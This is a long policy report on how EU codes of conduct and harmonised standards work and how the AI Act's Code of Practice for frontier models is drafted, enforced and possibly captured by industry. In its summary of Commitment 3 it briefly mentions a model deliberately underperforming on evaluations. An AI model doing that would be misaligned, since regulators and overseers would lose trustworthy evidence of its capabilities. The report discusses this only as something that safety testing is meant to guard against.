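# Lessons from EU Codes of Conduct and Harmonised Standards for Enforcing Frontier AI Safety Rules

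## How EU codes of conduct and harmonised standards work

The European Union regulates many products and services through a law that sets a goal, such as making toys or lifts safe, and a more detailed document that describes how a company can reach that goal. Legislators generally leave the detailed document to standards bodies, trade associations or appointed experts. A company can usually meet the law in some other way instead of following the document.

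The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, extends this method to the most advanced AI models. It requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that highly capable models could do to health, security, fundamental rights or society. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Whether a voluntary text can make a legal safety duty effective depends on whether companies act differently because of it, and whether anyone can do something about it when they do not. The EU has tried comparable texts since the 1980s, on subjects including car emissions and hate speech, so there is a record to consult.

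### Self-regulation and co-regulation

A code of conduct, also called a code of practice in EU laws, is a written set of commitments that companies choose to sign. Lawyers classify codes by whether a law backs them, and the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) officially defined the two categories, self-regulation and co-regulation. Under self-regulation, companies, employers and unions, non-governmental organisations or associations adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves", and the EU institutions need not take any position on them. Under co-regulation, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised private parties with attaining them. The term is also used more broadly for any arrangement in which law sets the goal and private parties write or administer the detailed rules for meeting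 it.

The 2003 definition of co-regulation was probably modelled on the "New Approach" to product rules, which the Commission launched in 1985. Verbruggen (2017) links the two in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation*. Under the New Approach, EU legislators wrote only the "essential requirements" for a product into law and left the technical means of meeting them to private standards bodies. The resulting idea of co-regulation is rather hierarchical, with private parties supplying the means to ends the legislator has decided.

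Legislators delegate to draw on outside expertise, act faster and reduce their own workload. The 2003 agreement cites the experience of the parties concerned, the need to adapt legislation to particular sectors, and the lighter legislative burden when the law can focus on essentials. It also describes the expected outcome as "swift and flexible". These reasons apply fairly strongly to AI, because the companies that train advanced models know most about how they work, and a testing method written into a statute could be obsolete before the statute took effect. Speed is the least certain of the three benefits. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act, on high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards meant to support them were late.

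A European Parliament committee was also worried about delegation. In a report by the Green member Monica Frassoni, it wanted Parliament to refuse any co-regulation law that lacked provisions for verification and a "call-back mechanism", according to the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003). The interinstitutional agreement required the underlying law to set out what would happen if parties did not comply or the arrangement failed. It also ruled out self-regulation and co-regulation wherever "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake".

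Read literally, that last limit would exclude several of the codes most relevant to this report. Hate speech and disinformation codes directly affect free expression, data protection codes affect privacy, and the AI Act counts harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks its Code must address. The limit no longer applies, since a new agreement replaced the 2003 text in 2016. The concern behind it remains, because deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political choice, even when it appears in a technical document.

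Despite official encouragement, EU legislators used these methods sparingly. Verbruggen cites policy researcher Andrea Renda's counts from the impact assessments that the Commission prepares before proposing a law. In 2008, 34% of them considered self-regulation and 21% considered co-regulation, but legislators rarely chose either. In environmental policy, the Commission proposed in 2002 that a directive should set a precise objective, a deadline and the means of enforcement, and that industry should then agree on how to meet the objective. By 2008, the EU had adopted no such agreement. Verbruggen tentatively suggests that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, feared losing influence, and that the official definitions were too rigid for practice. The EU therefore offers only a few cases, selected through a political process. They can illustrate how such arrangements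 succeed or break down, but they are not a sound basis for estimating a success rate.

### Degrees of legal attachment

The weakest arrangement is a free-standing pledge, a public promise that a company can break with little risk beyond criticism. The EU's disinformation code long had this form. The European Commission explained that signatories to the 2022 version chose which commitments to take on and were responsible for carrying them out, and that the Commission did not endorse the text.

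A pledge made under threat of law may read like any other voluntary pledge, but companies sign it knowing that legislation is the likely alternative. Advertising is an early example. At the start of the 1990s the Commission worried that differing national systems of advertising self-regulation would obstruct the single market, and it challenged the industry to coordinate them or face detailed EU rules. In 1992 the industry created the European Advertising Standards Alliance to coordinate them. Verbruggen considers the Commission's role so active that the arrangement could be called co-regulation, which suggests that the categories can overlap. The threat's effect depends on how likely companies think a law is. The Commission can propose one, but Parliament and the Council must pass it.

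The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses codes as a benchmark of compliance. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the systemic risks of their services, and cooperating through a code is one of the measures it lists. If such a company signs a code, an independent auditor must check every year whether it keeps its commitments. The disinformation code became part of this system on 1 July 2025. *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) describes this as a move from self-regulation to co-regulation. But when the hate speech code was also brought into the system, the Commission specified that taking part in a code "does not in itself presume compliance with the DSA", as Stieffatre reported in *European Commission officially integrates code of conduct on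 countering hate speech*.

Sources disagree about how voluntary a benchmark remains. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, argues that the DSA codes create de facto legal obligations for the largest platforms. The think tank Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (2025) comes close to the same view, saying that a platform that stays out has to explain how else it will meet its duties and could face proceedings and fines if the explanation fails. However, Hermanns notes that any signatory of the disinformation code may withdraw. Griffin's argument is a reading of the statute, and only companies' conduct can show whether they feel the pressure it implies.

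The AI Act goes a little further and accepts a code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk (the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market) may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, or comply with such a standard. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A signatory thus starts with a ready-made account of how it meets its duties, while a company outside the Code has to construct one. Signing affects how a company demonstrates compliance, but the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, can still examine a signatory and conclude that it has broken the law.

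The AI Act originally let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) abolished that power in July 2026. According to its preamble, formal approval was unnecessary because the codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers can now rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

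Harmonised standards carry the strongest legal effect, a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements, until someone shows otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act extends this rule to general-purpose AI models, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If a standard covers cybersecurity but not dangerous capabilities, a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity on dangerous capabilities.

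If a company follows a standard that carries a presumption of conformity, an authority that doubts the product must show where it falls short of the law. Signing a code gives a company a weaker defence, because the authority can ask from the outset whether the code's measures were enough in its case. Stronger legal force is therefore not an improvement in itself. It makes following the text more valuable, but it also makes a poor text more harmful, because authorities remain free to act when a pledge is weak but must overcome the presumption when a standard is weak.

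Seven cases make up most of the relevant record. Two of them changed their legal attachment along the way.

| Case | Year | Subject | Signatories or authors | Legal attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car CO2 agreement | 1998 | Average CO2 emissions of new cars | European carmakers' association; Japanese and Korean associations made parallel pledges | Pledge under threat of law |
| Phone charger memorandum | 2009 | A common charger for mobile phones | Apple, Nokia, Samsung and other manufacturers | Pledge under threat of law |
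| Hate speech code | 2016 | Illegal hate speech online | Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube at first | Pledge; DSA benchmark since 2025 |
| Disinformation code | 2018 | Disinformation online | Platforms, advertising firms, fact-checkers and others | Pledge; DSA benchmark since 2025 |
| Data protection codes | Since 2018 | Handling of personal data | Associations representing companies that handle data | Way to demonstrate compliance |
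| Harmonised product standards | Since 1985 | Safety and performance of products | European standards bodies | Presumption of conformity |
| AI Code | 2025 | Transparency, copyright and safety of general-purpose AI models | Independent experts wrote it; AI companies sign it | Way to demonstrate compliance |

### Four tests of a code

Cases this different need common measures. Four are useful: uptake, monitoring, enforcement and capture.

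A code's uptake depends on which companies sign, which commitments they accept and whether they stay. A count of signatures can mislead because very few companies build the most advanced AI models, and the absence of one of them may matter more than the presence of a dozen smaller firms. Companies may also accept only part of a code. Each signatory of the 2022 disinformation code chose from its 44 commitments and 128 measures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists xAI as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter, so xAI must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Nobody signs harmonised standards, so the equivalent measure is how many manufacturers use them.

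Monitoring means that someone outside a company can check whether it keeps its commitments. The commitments must be specific enough to check, and the checker needs access to information that is comparable between companies. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office must aim for regular reports on the measures that signatories take "and their outcomes", with performance indicators where appropriate. The DSA has similar language for its codes and adds the yearly audit. However, Interface found in late 2025 that no standardised method existed for auditing compliance with a code, so the obligation to audit does not guarantee a good audit.

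Enforcement covers what happens to a company that breaks its commitments. For a pledge made under threat of legislation, the sanction is a new law, which arrives late and also applies to the companies that kept their promises. Under the DSA and the AI Act, the sanction can be a fine, but breaking a code commitment does not automatically break the law, so the authority has to connect the broken commitment to a legal duty. Code commitments can also help a company, because the Commission must take them into account when it sets the amount of a fine under the AI Act. The existence of a legal power is weak evidence of enforcement. Stronger evidence is that an authority has used the power quickly and that the company then changed its behaviour.

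Regulatory capture means that rules or their enforcement are bent to favour the regulated industry over the public. It is the hardest of the four to establish. Industry involvement alone doesn't show capture, because companies' knowledge is one of the reasons for delegating in the first place, and a company's objection may be both self-serving and correct. Better evidence would be that a requirement was dropped from a draft after companies opposed it, without a sound public reason, or that a supervisor repeatedly accepted less than the text required. Griffin expects the largest platforms' interests to dominate negotiations over DSA codes, since drafting takes time and staff that smaller organisations lack. Interface sees a difficulty on the public side, because the Commission both helps create codes and enforces the law they serve. Officials who have spent a year persuading companies to sign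 a code have some reason to be patient with them afterwards.

The four tests are in tension. Drafters can get full uptake by asking for little, while a demanding code may drive away the companies whose participation matters most. Precise indicators make monitoring easier but give companies a fixed target they can meet with minimal effort. A high score on one test therefore has to be judged alongside the other three.

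Signatories can comply fully with a code without changing the outcomes it targets. For example, a platform could keep a promise to review complaints about illegal posts within a day while the number of illegal posts stays constant. The disinformation code has separate indicators for compliance and effects. Service-level indicators track what signatories do to carry out their commitments, and structural indicators are meant to track the code's overall effect on disinformation. The Commission has called the code "an effective tool to limit the spread of online disinformation", but the structural indicators that could test this claim have lagged. In February 2025, Hermanns reports, the Commission was still calling on signatories to implement them.

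A code can also be wrongly credited with an improvement. Average emissions from new cars may fall because fuel becomes expensive and buyers choose smaller cars, regardless of what manufacturers promised. Crediting a code requires some estimate of what would have happened without it, based for example on companies that did not sign or on the trend before the code began. This is even harder for advanced AI because the Code's safety provisions mostly target severe, rare events. Several years could pass without a disaster whether or not the Code was effective.

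## What the AI Act and its Code of Practice require of the most advanced models

The AI Act's strictest rules on models apply to companies that develop general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets out these companies' duties in four short clauses. The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns those duties into procedures over forty pages, but leaves some of the most important judgments to the companies.

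### Which models count

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which is ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but a company can calculate it before training starts, when it can't yet test the model's capabilities.

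The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the quality or size of the training data. Designation could become more important over time, because better algorithms allow companies to reach the same capabilities with less computation. For this reason, the Act's preamble calls for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. In July 2026 it was still 10^25.

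So far the more visible problem has been that the threshold catches too many models. In 2024 a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models above the threshold at about 33, while the Code's drafters had expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models, but they suggest that the threshold covers more than the most advanced models.

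Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they meet the threshold because, as the Act's preamble notes, they reserve computing capacity well before a large training run. In its notification, a provider may argue, with evidence, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the argument fails, the model keeps its classification. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

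### The four duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that could arise in the EU from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
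- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The requirements for the most advanced models come on top of the duties that Article 53 of the EU AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

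The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later for new models and will gain it in August 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The Act is less clear about a company's obligations for a powerful model that it does not release. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats internal uses as covered if they are essential to providing a product or service to others, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses its strongest model only for its own research may still have fewer obligations than a company that sells a weaker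 one.

An authority would have trouble enforcing the four duties from their wording alone. It could not easily show that two days of testing was too little, or that an incident report filed after three weeks was late.

### The ten commitments

The Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts wrote, addresses this with ten commitments, each divided into measures. Commitment 1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the company to write a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it manages systemic risk. The Framework must state at what points in development the company will run extra tests, what safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The company must review the Framework at least once a year after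 release and record any failure to follow it. The AI Office can then compare what the company did with what it had planned.

Commitment 2 limits a company's freedom to decide which risks deserve attention. Every signatory must examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

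It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each identified risk could materialise.

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of those risks and is fairly specific about testing. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be as imprecise as a label such as "moderate" or "critical", and two companies may use the same label for quite different risks.

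Commitment 4 leaves the most to companies' judgment. A company may proceed with a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the company decides what is acceptable. It must "describe and justify" how it decides, using "appropriate systemic risk tiers". These tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and the company must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must add protections and reassess the model, and if necessary withhold or withdraw it.

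An inspector can therefore check whether a company defined its tiers, tested against them and acted on the results. Showing that a tier was too lenient is much harder, because the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe to compare it with. There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, since nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI-enabled pandemic with much confidence, and an official number could give a false impression of precision. But a company with a high tolerance for risk and thorough documentation could still meet most of the procedural requirements.

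Commitments 5 and 6 both require protections, but Commitment 6 is far more detailed. Commitment 5, on the model's behaviour, asks for mitigations that are "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives examples, such as filtering training data or limiting access to vetted users, but none is compulsory. Under Commitment 6, on security, a company must be able to withstand at least insiders and a criminal group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must encrypt unreleased model parameters with at least 256-bit security and recheck who can access them at least every six months. It can substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. The difference in detail is probably because cybersecurity has decades of established practice, while the control of AI behaviour has very little.

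Commitment 7 requires a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, although related models can share one. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples help the AI Office check whether a reported score reflects what the model did.

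Commitment 8 deals with who inside the company is responsible for risk, and Commitment 9 turns "without undue delay" into deadlines in days. Commitment 10 requires the company to keep detailed technical records for ten years and provide them on request. It also requires the company to publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The public may therefore see much less than the AI Office does.

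Two definitions in the Code affect almost all of these commitments. The Code (Samwald and colleagues) defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best available, and "state of the art" as the forefront beyond that. The baseline therefore depends on what the regulated companies already do. It can rise without anyone amending the Code, which is useful in a fast-moving field, but a weak method that every company accepts would also count as best practice.

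The other is an exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. If a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant tests and presents no materially different risk, the company can skip outside evaluation and the published summary. A model on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference even though it never went through the Code's full assessment, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The exemption should matter little for models that advance the frontier, which by definition score higher than their predecessors, but it could matter more for cheaper versions released afterwards.

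### One model from training to incident

Suppose Larkfield, an invented US company that has signed the Code, commits the computing budget for its first large model, Heron, and starts training it on 1 February 2027. Its computers perform 10^19 operations a second, so training will pass 10^25 operations after a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Larkfield already knows this on 1 February, so its two weeks for notifying the Commission start then.

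Larkfield releases Heron in the EU on 1 September. On 10 November it learns that attackers used Heron to break into an electricity company's control systems and permanently disable part of the grid. It resolves the incident on 20 December. If Larkfield uses all the time that the rules allow, it produces these documents:

| Document | Recipient | Deadline | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification that Heron will meet the threshold | Commission | 15 February 2027 | Two weeks after the company knows |
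| Safety and Security Framework, unredacted | AI Office | 22 March 2027 | Internal approval within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; delivery within five business days of approval |
| Mandate for a representative in the EU | The representative; AI Office on request | Before 1 September 2027 | Before release, for companies based outside the EU |
| Model Report | AI Office | 1 September 2027 | By release |
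| Initial incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 12 November 2027 | Two days after learning of the model's involvement |
| Intermediate incident report | Same | 10 December 2027 | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final incident report | Same | 18 February 2028 | 60 days after resolution |
| Updated Model Report | AI Office | No fixed date | "Reasonable" time to complete, then five business days after approval |

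The requirement to appoint a representative comes from Article 54, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in its *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The representative verifies that the provider has met its obligations. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking them, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

Larkfield sends the AI Office no scheduled documents during the more than five months between the Framework and the Model Report, when it does most of its testing. It tests Heron at the points it chose in its Framework and completes a full risk assessment before release. It delivers the Model Report as Heron goes on sale, or up to 15 business days late, by 22 September, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report with the reasons for proceeding. The Code does not require the AI Office's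 approval before release, so if the office disagrees with Larkfield's reasoning, people will usually be using the model already.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. Larkfield has two days because the attack irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It would have had five days for a serious cybersecurity breach alone, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The initial report covers basic facts such as the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can wait until the final report.

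The deadline for the initial report starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that monitors poorly could therefore report months after an attack and still be on time. The Code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents.

An incident like this would probably also undermine the reasoning in Heron's Model Report, and Larkfield would then have to reassess the model and update the report. Even without an incident, Larkfield would generally have to update the report by 1 March 2028 if Heron had changed and was still among its most capable models. It would also have to complete a new assessment and the updated report before releasing any new tools for Heron that materially changed the model's risks.

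### What signing changes in law

Larkfield could do all of this on time and still break the AI Act, for instance if Heron posed a serious risk that the Code's measures had failed to reduce. Signing the Code gives it a way to demonstrate compliance but no presumption of conformity, both under Article 53(4), which covers the duties for all general-purpose models, and under Article 55(2), which covers systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

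The Commission first had to decide whether the Code was good enough to rely on. On 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply, it published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. The AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code separately and reached the same conclusion. Both bodies were judging the Code's text, before any signatory had a record of following it. Article 56 also requires them to monitor whether participants achieve the Code's objectives.

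Signatories mainly gain predictability. For them, the Commission will "focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code", according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory can therefore expect questions about known measures and deadlines, while a company that hasn't signed would have to argue about what "adequate" means. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce for signatories that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. This gives them a say in how the text is interpreted and helps the office learn early where companies find it unclear.

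A company that does not sign the Code still has all four duties, and the Act does not specify what form "alternative adequate means of compliance" should take. The Code's commitments do not bind a non-signatory, so it has more freedom over its methods and documents. For example, it would not have to meet the Code's two-day deadline, but it would still have to report an incident without undue delay. Soder and Prović expect that such companies may face greater scrutiny, and they describe the Code as an indication of how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. A non-signatory whose practices fell well short of the Code would probably have to explain why they were adequate.

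The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) ended the Commission's power to give a code "general validity". The regulation also made the Commission responsible for assessing whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. This assessment has replaced formal approval, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act still refer to companies that do not adhere to an "approved" code.

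Article 56(9) of the AI Act also lets the Commission adopt common rules for implementing the duties if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Using this power to impose detailed rules on important companies that stay outside the Code would be awkward, because the Commission would first have to conclude that the text it endorsed in 2025 is no longer good enough.

### How the Commission is interpreting Commitment 8

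A code that depends on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" needs someone to say what they mean in practice. Commitment 8 is an early example. Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk:

- oversight, normally by a board committee or an independent body;
- ownership, by the executives whose work creates the risk;
- support and monitoring, for instance by a chief risk officer;
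- assurance, for instance by a head of internal audit.

The company allocates them "as suitable" for its structure. Measure 8.1 then describes one arrangement in detail. A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, but this does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

On 28 October 2026, fifteen months after the Code's publication and almost three months after enforcement began, the European Commission department that includes the AI Office published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report covers all of Commitment 8 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the text much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose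 of the provision. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). It compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

Whether a company complies can depend on how the rule is interpreted. Suppose Larkfield's head of research is also the executive who monitors systemic risk. The Code's model arrangement bars the person who monitors risk from also running research or product development, so Larkfield cannot use the presumption. It may still comply on a literal reading, because the general rule requires only a clear and suitable allocation of responsibilities. Its position is much weaker on a reading based on purpose, since a head of research who wants to release a model is poorly placed to challenge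 the release. Proportionality might excuse the arrangement in a company of thirty people, and the Code has simpler requirements for small firms, but one of the largest developers would find that argument difficult to make.

The Code supports the reading based on purpose, because signatories accept that its commitments should be interpreted in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. It is unclear whether a report of this kind counts as such guidance. Even if it does not, a company that departs from the checklist can expect the AI Office to ask for an explanation.

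## Who writes the rules, and the evidence of industry capture

Because the Code leaves so many judgments to the companies it covers, it matters who wrote it and who influenced the writers. Campaign groups argue that large technology companies weakened the text, while several of those companies argue that it requires more than the AI Act does. Both complaints could be right about different clauses, so comparing successive drafts is more useful than counting the people who attended the meetings.

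### A test for capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture fairly strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). On their definition, an industry captures regulation when its own deliberate efforts repeatedly turn the rules, or their application, away from the public interest and towards its own. They call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regime, and weak if industry influence makes the rules less effective but the public still benefits from them.

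For a drafting process, the definition suggests three conditions:

- companies had access to the authors that other interested parties lacked;
- the authors changed the text towards a position that companies had already stated;
- the change had no good public-interest reason.

All three have to hold, because companies with excellent access may still fail to get the changes they want, and a change they asked for may improve the text, for instance if a draft required a test that does not work.

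The test can also miss real capture. It works only if the industry did not write the starting text, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. It also misses concessions that drafters make in advance because they expect companies to reject anything stronger.

### The 2018 disinformation code

In 2018 the Commission convened a forum of two groups to produce a code on disinformation. Online platforms, advertisers and advertising associations formed the working group that wrote the text. A Sounding Board, whose members included media organisations, fact-checkers and academics, could only comment on it. That September, just before the Commission published the code, the Sounding Board unanimously rejected it. Its members complained that the code had no common approach, meaningful commitments, measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and refused to call it self-regulation.

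The platforms helped write the code, so they could hardly have had better access. Their role also makes the second condition hard to apply, because there is no independent draft from which the text could have moved. The code's weakness is consistent with capture, but also with the Commission's weak bargaining position. No law backed the code, so platforms could have refused to sign a stronger one.

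There was a public-interest reason for letting platforms write the code: most disinformation is legal, and officials who tell platforms how to treat legal speech come close to censorship. That is a good argument for keeping officials out of decisions about particular posts, but it does not explain why the code lacked measurable objectives for tasks such as closing fake accounts. The 2022 version included many more indicators, although by then the platforms had several years of experience with reporting. Weak capture seems a reasonable description of the 2018 text, though nobody can point to a specific clause that the industry removed.

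### The committee that writes AI standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its harmonised standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not the most advanced models. The committee is still relevant to those models because a harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code, and the same bodies might well write it.

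Individual experts draft the standards in working groups, which seek consensus. National standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany, then consult their own members and vote. Four European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions receive EU funding to take part but cannot vote.

A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, so its experts can make the same point in a working group on behalf of different countries. An anonymous participant told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (*Bias baked in*, 2025) that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, described the same tactic on the record. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three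 national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national body's agreed position, which limits this influence but doesn't remove it.

The share of experts who represent industry is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who were apparently involved in JTC 21. Of these, 55% represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9%, came from civil society. In February 2026, the European Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

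These findings may be less contradictory than they look. Without the consultants, companies account for only 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified, so whether industry has a majority depends on whether consultants count as industry. If some consultants answered the questionnaire as "independents", its results could show the opposite majority in much the same group of people.

Both sources also have gaps. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed many of them. Consultants may also be more eager than civil servants to advertise committee work. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission holds no official statistics, but around the time of the search it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

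Membership of the national committees matters more for the final vote, and civil society is less well represented there. It made up 4% of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one, while industry had more than half the seats in both. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.

The best-documented dispute inside JTC 21 nevertheless went against the large companies. According to an expert who took part, US technology companies pushed the committee to adopt an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management systems that the AI Act requires. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. But the standard deals with risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line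 and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the Act's requirement.

In this case companies had privileged access and a clear position, but did not get the text they wanted. They had a respectable public reason for their position, because common international standards make compliance cheaper for companies that sell in several countries. The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that such delays were intentional, but offered no direct evidence.

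The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and adopt rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations or receive the minutes directly. It also argued that its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude experts from AI companies, whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair reason not to exclude those experts, but the Commission could still require them to disclose their interests publicly.

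In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the standards go through "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them, and that the Commission is working to increase civil society participation. Anjinho also suggested several ways to get the standards bodies to be more open. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether industry dominates the committee. Outsiders will find that hard to establish for any particular standard without minutes or affiliations.

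### How the experts wrote the Code

The Commission kept companies further from the drafting of the AI Code. In September 2024 it appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups. The experts wrote three drafts and a final version, and about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. Because companies did not write the first draft, readers can compare it with later versions to see in which direction the text changed.

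Participants did not have equal access to the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes separate workshops for companies that develop general-purpose models. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The roughly 350 other organisations attended working groups and large plenary meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. Sources told the investigators that minutes of the company workshops were promised to participants but never circulated. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

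The AI Act itself favoured the companies, because it provides for developers and national authorities to take part in the drafting and gives others a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the result as a possible compromise, in which civil society gained a place the Act did not guarantee and companies got direct access. But Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a few hours of direct discussion with the drafters probably gives more influence than a large share of the votes in an online poll.

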